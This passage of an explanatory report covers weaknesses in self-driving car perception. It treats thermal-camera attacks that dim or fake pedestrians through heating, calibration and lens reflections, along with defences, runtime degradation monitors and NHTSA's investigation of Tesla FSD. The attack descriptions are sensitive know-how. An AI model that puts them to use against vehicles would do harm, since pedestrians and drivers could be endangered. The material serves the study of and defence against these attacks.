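One weakness comes from equalisation, which converts a wide range of temperatures into 256 shades of grey. Cameras normally use a method that keeps detail in crowded parts of the range, but in scenes with widely varying temperatures the method becomes nearly linear:

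brightness = 255 × (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

In a thermal image with a 20°C background, a 34°C pedestrian who is the warmest thing in view gets the full brightness of 255. If sun-heated metal at 90°C enters the view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 51. An attacker can cause the same dimming with a heat source that gives off no visible light. On stored images, strong heating cut the pedestrian-detection scores of three detectors from 35%, 30% and 73% mAP to below 10%. The paper's headline figure is a 50% drop, but these scores fell by at least two thirds.

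A second weakness comes from calibration, in which the camera regularly measures its own heat pattern and subtracts it from the image. If a hot object is in view during the measurement, the camera can record it as part of the pattern and keep subtracting it after it is gone. This leaves a dark shape in the image for up to several minutes, and if the shape resembles a person, detectors report a pedestrian. The third weakness, reflections inside the lens, can also create false pedestrians.

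The researchers then mounted the cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h past a real pedestrian beside a heat source. In a separate test, they drove 500 metres with a false shape left by calibration.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed (range over three detectors) | False pedestrian reported (lowest of three detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | 83.6% |

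The camera that was easiest to blind was the hardest to fill with false pedestrians, so neither column alone would identify the safest product.

These tests used real roads and real sensors, but the results are still component-level and come from research models. In at least some of the tests, the researchers had also set the FLIR camera to behave linearly, to represent a scene with varied temperatures. Such scenes are not unusual. At one common setting, between 19% and 61% of the images in three thermal datasets would have triggered the linear behaviour without an attacker.

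### Defences and their objections

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the worst case into the training objective:

min over θ of E_(x,y) max_(δ∈Δ) ℓ(h_θ(δ(x)), y)

For each training image, the software searches the changes in Δ for the one that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

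The objection to adversarial training is that the model learns to resist the perturbations it was trained on, Δ, and little else. A network trained against tiny pixel changes has no particular protection from a poster or a heat lamp. What counts as an error also varies by task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested adversarial training and other defences on sign recognition and on estimates of the distance to the car ahead, using the YOLO detector and OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public. An attack on distance only has to make the car seem further away, without hiding it or changing its class, so training a network to resist misreading signs would not prepare it for that attack.

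#### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer. Randomised smoothing, a common method, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the answer that most copies receive. With two classes, noise of standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the copies agreeing, the answer cannot change unless the total alteration exceeds

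R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total alteration is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 99% agreement, R is 0.58.

Spread over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that limit allows each value to change by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. A sticker covering 50 × 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.3 makes a change of size 26, about 45 times the limit. The proof is sound, but it covers only changes far smaller than a sticker like this makes. It also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, so it can certify that a model will keep missing a pedestrian it already misses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, which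 fits this kind of bound much better than it fits stickers, posters or lasers.

#### Tracking over time

A tracker can keep an object for a while after the detector loses it, and can require several detections before it accepts a new one. This may explain why attacks with misdetection rates over 70% failed on whole systems. If a tracker drops an object only after ten misses in a row, and each frame independently has a 70% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the object in all ten frames of a given run is less than 3%.

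But an attacker can target the tracker too. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a physical attack that shifts a detected object's box so that the tracker follows a path the real object isn't taking. Trackers also don't protect against errors that last. The false pedestrians in the calibration tests stayed in view for minutes, far longer than any tracker could reasonably delay braking.

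#### Several sensors

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. In general, for two sensors with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p (1 − p)

A correlation of only 0.1 between the two sensors' failures raises the chance that both fail at once from 0.01% to 0.11%. Fog creates such a correlation because it weakens both sensors at the same time. An attacker can create a much stronger one by choosing an object or a moment that defeats both sensors, or by waiting until conditions have already disabled one.

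Fusion systems often give a thermal camera more weight in the dark, when it is most useful because the ordinary camera records little. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns that a false heat signal can then dominate the combined decision. In that case, the car is effectively relying on the thermal camera alone.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues measured the effect on two networks that combine ordinary and thermal images. Heating cut pedestrian mAP by 80 percentage points in the network that merged the images pixel by pixel, and by 31 points in DAMSDet, which selects features from each image. The ordinary images were intact in both cases. However, DAMSDet detected more of the false pedestrians created by lens reflections, reporting up to 98.0% of them, compared with 91.1% for the other network. The researchers attribute this to DAMSDet's tendency to select thermal features in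 poor light.

The stage at which a system combines its sensor data therefore matters. Gupta and Passerone explain that early fusion mixes the data before the system can check each sensor separately, so one corrupted stream can contaminate everything downstream. Late fusion produces separate decisions that the system can compare, but it loses some of the accuracy of joint processing. Companies also use very different hardware. In the survey's list, Tesla uses 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Testing an attack on one of these vehicles therefore gives only weak evidence about how it would affect the other.

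Comparing sensors also misses attacks that leave them in agreement. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) placed false lidar points directly behind a real car from the victim's viewpoint. The camera image showed a car in that direction, and a single camera judges distance poorly, so the two sensors appeared to agree. The researchers demonstrated this with physical equipment, but not fully with both vehicles moving. One of them, Spencer Hallyburton, told Autonomous Vehicle International that overlapping stereo cameras would be a better check on distance. He added that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the cameras and lidar agree, or what the car should do when they don't.

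### Does resistance to attacks help in bad weather?

A model that withstands every change in Δ also performs well on average across them, because the average of a set of losses can never exceed the largest. If Δ covers all fog up to a certain density, worst-case robustness therefore includes robustness to ordinary fog of that kind. But a model that performs well on average can still fail on particular changes, as did the detector with one bad shirt per pedestrian.

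In practice, Δ seldom contains fog. Most adversarial training uses small pixel changes, which teach a network to rely less on fine texture, whereas fog removes contrast over large areas. Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training made classifiers of small photographs more accurate under noise and many kinds of blur, but less accurate under fog and reduced contrast. Using adversarial training to protect a car against attacks could therefore make its perception less accurate in fog.

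Weaker evidence suggests that ordinary variation in training images helps against attacks that resemble natural change. In the thermal tests, YOLOv8's scores fell more gradually than those of the other two detectors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest this is because it had trained on images with altered brightness and contrast. At the highest temperature, it kept up to 25% mAP for cars, compared with 15% or less for the others, but its pedestrian score still fell below 10%.

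Fixing the cause of a fault can help against both attacks and natural conditions. University of Florida (2026) notes that natural heat sources can trigger the same faults as malicious ones. The researchers' improved signal processing cut the loss from equalisation from 50% to 4%, and it should help in hot weather even when there is no attack. Weather can also help attackers. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and darkness as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack. Some altered signs look normal by day and fool a classifier only when headlights shine on them.

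### Does a model that adapts on the road give attackers a new way in?

An attack on a fixed network ends when the altered object leaves the scene. Test-time adaptation could let the effect outlast the object.

Test-time adaptation could also spread an attack's effect to other images. When a network recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch, instead of keeping them fixed, every image in the batch affects how the network processes the others. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) added a small share of malicious images to a batch and changed image classifiers' predictions for other images that they had not altered.

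The closest evidence from a car's sensors comes from the thermal camera's calibration, a simple form of online adaptation. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that its correction follows a moving average, the same formula that updates an averaged teacher model. Both adjust to whatever persists in recent data, so a hot object that stays in the camera's view long enough can leave a false pedestrian behind.

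Neither experiment attacked a driving network as it adapted, so the size of the danger on the road is unknown. P2-TTA, which checks its updates against the car's motion, might reject some harmful ones, but Fang and colleagues tested it with inaccurate positions, not falsified ones. A fixed teacher would limit how far an attacker could move the model, and regular resets would limit how long the damage lasted. However, an attacker who knew the reset schedule could start again after each reset.

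## Can a car tell that its perception has become unreliable?

A car on the road has no correct labels to check its perception against, so it has to infer from indirect signs that something has gone wrong. This is the job of a runtime monitor, software that runs alongside the perception model and raises an alarm when the model's outputs look untrustworthy. The monitor can only change what the car does next, since it doesn't adapt the model or the test data.

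### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest sign is the model's own confidence, because the model computes it anyway. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes the network knows, so even an object unlike any of them gets one of their labels. They also depend on the size of the raw scores. Scores of 2 for "vehicle" and 0 for "background" give a confidence of 88%. If glare strengthens the features and doubles both scores, confidence rises to 98%, although glare adds no information about the object. If fog halves the scores, confidence falls to 73%. Low confidence can therefore be a useful warning in some poor conditions but absent in others.

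When an object detector misses a pedestrian completely, it outputs no box for that pedestrian, so the planner receives no low score as a warning. The detector's remaining boxes may all have high scores.

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

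ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes in fog. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 90%, but only 360 (60%) are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 60%, and 220 (55%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percentage points.

A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) over all driving and still be overconfident in fog. Suppose it gives every box a confidence of 90%, and 2% of the boxes come from fog. If 90.6% of the clear-weather boxes and 60% of the foggy ones are correct, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero. To find the 30-point gap, an engineer has to calculate the error separately for fog, which requires labelled foggy images.

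Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a model's confidence, divides all raw scores by a constant T chosen on labelled images. With two classes, lowering an unjustified 90% confidence in fog to 60% takes a T of about 5.4. The same T would also lower a justified 90% in clear air to 60%, so the car would have to detect fog before it could correct its confidence.

Test-time adaptation by entropy minimisation can make confidence even less informative, because it would make a confidence-based monitor raise fewer alarms whether or not the model had become more accurate.

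### Other signs of trouble

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. If three networks steer 2, 3 and 4 degrees left, their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees. If dust covers the road and they steer 8 degrees left, 1 degree left and 9 degrees right, the standard deviation rises to 7 degrees, and the monitor raises an alarm. Running three networks takes three times as much computation as running one and, as in differential testing, they may all make the same mistake.

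A version that takes less computation, which Stocco and colleagues used on their small cars, runs one network repeatedly with some units switched off. It would have caught 21 of the 25 failures that had not shown up in simulation, but it would also have flagged about 22 of the 61 settings that were fine, a false-alarm rate of 36%. That rate is acceptable when each alarm means one more run on an indoor track, but not in a real car.

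Other monitors measure how far an image is from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f holds the image's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features in training. With a single feature, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. An autoencoder's reconstruction error serves the same purpose.

An image's distance from the training data doesn't determine how dangerous the scene is, though. A street with oddly painted houses may be far from the training data but easy to drive through. A pedestrian in dark clothes covers so few pixels that the image as a whole can look ordinary even when the detector misses them.

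SelfOracle, a tool from 2020, is designed to predict a car's misbehaviour, such as leaving the road. Its autoencoder learns to reconstruct images from normal driving. SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors on those images and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of these errors would exceed it. It also smooths the errors over recent frames, so one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm. In the Udacity simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds in advance.

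The monitor is also subject to distribution shift, because the chosen false-alarm rate holds only in driving conditions similar to those in the normal images. If engineers set the threshold in one city and the car moves to another, harmless differences in the buildings may cause far more false alarms.

Engineers can also train a classifier to recognise fog, glare or a dirty lens directly. The classifier needs labelled examples of each condition and may miss conditions that nobody labelled. Cars with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings, although fog or an attacker may affect more than one sensor.

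### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception is degraded during 0.5% of driving. A monitor detects the problem during 95% of that time and raises a false alarm during 2% of the rest. In 100,000 seconds of driving, or about 28 hours, the totals are as follows.

| | Perception degraded (seconds) | Perception working (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 1,990 |
| No alarm | 25 | 97,510 |

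The alarm is correct for only 475 of the 2,465 seconds it is on, or about 19%. If each false alarm lasts five seconds, the driver gets about 14 an hour and will probably learn to ignore real alarms too.

Even if the monitor caught all of the degraded driving, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise only from 19% to 20%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the original monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.5%.

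The answer also depends on where the car drives. On a foggy coast where perception is degraded 10% of the time, 84% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of clear and degraded images, 98% would be. Detection and false-alarm rates from such a test can be accurate and still mislead readers about what a driver would experience.

### How early an alarm has to come

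A car can reduce false alarms by waiting until the signs have lasted for a second or two, but it may not have that long to respond.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead that its cameras have not detected. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to understand an alert and start braking, the car covers 69 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres. The alert therefore has to come at least 133 metres before the stopped vehicle, which leaves the monitor about 0.6 seconds to detect that perception has failed. A correct alert one second before impact would not help, because the driver would not have time to brake.

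A detection rate means little unless we know how long before a crash the alarm had to sound. A monitor that always raised the alarm half a second before a crash could score 100% if the test counted any alarm before impact, but 0% if the test required three seconds' notice.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into late warnings from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

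FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a runtime monitor that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

#### What NHTSA has found so far

When the first stage ended on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

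On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which the agency must do before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In the document opening the analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA raised its estimate of the number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million and added six recent incidents that might be related.

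NHTSA has not found that FSD is defective and still refers to an "alleged defect". It describes the reviewed crashes in fairly definite terms, but it presents the wider failure of the monitor, in both the original and updated versions, as a concern based on the crash data.

The nine crashes cannot give a failure rate either, because a list of crashes leaves out the times when an alert came in time and the driver took over, as well as all the false alarms. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

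#### Tesla's position

Tesla says the driver remains responsible. According to a footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the driver must actively supervise the vehicle, which is not autonomous.

Tesla has also changed the monitor. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Newsday (2026) reported that Tesla told regulators the three would not have occurred, which is a stronger claim because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla did not attribute the other six crashes to the lack of the update. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

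Tesla also has a different remedy for glare, called direct photon counting. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company described it as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a presentation on the technique secret, arguing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Tesla did not immediately respond to Newsday's request for comment on the upgraded investigation.

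Tesla's public messages have been much less cautious than its footnote. NHTSA quotes posts in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and the company said that the system can drive in whiteouts. The agency has asked Tesla whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has.

#### The evidence NHTSA requested

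Those questions are part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests. Several of them cover the figures needed to judge a monitor:

- **Range by condition.** NHTSA wants the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, or comparable test data.
- **Timing.** It asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages.
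- **Right and wrong alarms.** For two versions of the monitor, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. It also asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust.
- **Trade-offs.** Tesla must describe any changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses.

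NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any studies of the effect on safety. If many alarms were false, the change would have annoyed drivers less, but it would also have made correct alarms easier to overlook.

NHTSA also requests the emails, technical reports and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already submitted. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, and the test records could show how large that benefit was and in which conditions.

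Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the trade-offs from reducing false alarms. Answers about detection distances and alert times were still due in August. In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open, with no public sign of a recall or a final decision on the alleged defect.

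### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car or its driver acts on it.

#### Slowing down

The mildest response is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the car can still detect an obstacle. If that distance is D, the reaction time is t and the car brakes at a rate a, its speed v has to satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ D

If fog cuts D to 60 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can drive at up to 86 km/h and still stop in time. If a slippery road halves its braking, the limit drops to 63 km/h. With its full braking but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the limit is 57 km/h. The distances that NHTSA requested from Tesla are important because D is hard to know.

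Waymo describes a response of this kind in its account of winter driving. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city, so another car can receive a warning about ice before reaching it. The account is Waymo's own and includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

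#### Handing over or stopping

Handing control to a person works only if the person is ready to take over, and a robotaxi has no driver to alert. NHTSA noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene.

A car can also stop, but stopping in a lane in thick fog risks a collision from behind. Pulling over is safer if there is a hard shoulder, but the car must find the shoulder and check that it is empty using the same perception system it has just flagged as unreliable.

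The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. If p is that probability, a response is worthwhile when

p × (harm avoided if the alarm is right) > (1 − p) × (cost if it is wrong)

For the monitor in the base-rate example, p is 19%, so the harm avoided must be more than about four times the harm a false alarm causes. Slowing by 20 km/h easily meets this condition. An emergency stop on a motorway may not, so a sensible policy is to slow down at the first sign of trouble and stop only if the signs persist or grow stronger.

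#### Refusing the trip

Waymo describes deciding in advance where and when its cars can drive. It says that it studies the different forms of winter weather, designs its system for them, and validates the result on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. It says it then expands its service with guidelines on when its cars may operate in local conditions. The Tesla investigation, by contrast, concerns a monitor that has to detect unreliable perception during the trip. The comparison is uneven because Waymo's account comes from a company blog, while the Tesla account comes from a regulator examining crashes.

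Even with advance testing and weather forecasts, self-driving cars need a monitor that can detect unreliable perception within seconds. Testing each condition in advance did not prevent Waymo's recall over standing water in May 2026. A weather forecast would not help much with low sun or a sudden cloud of dust, and a company that cancelled every trip with possible glare would hardly operate on sunny days.
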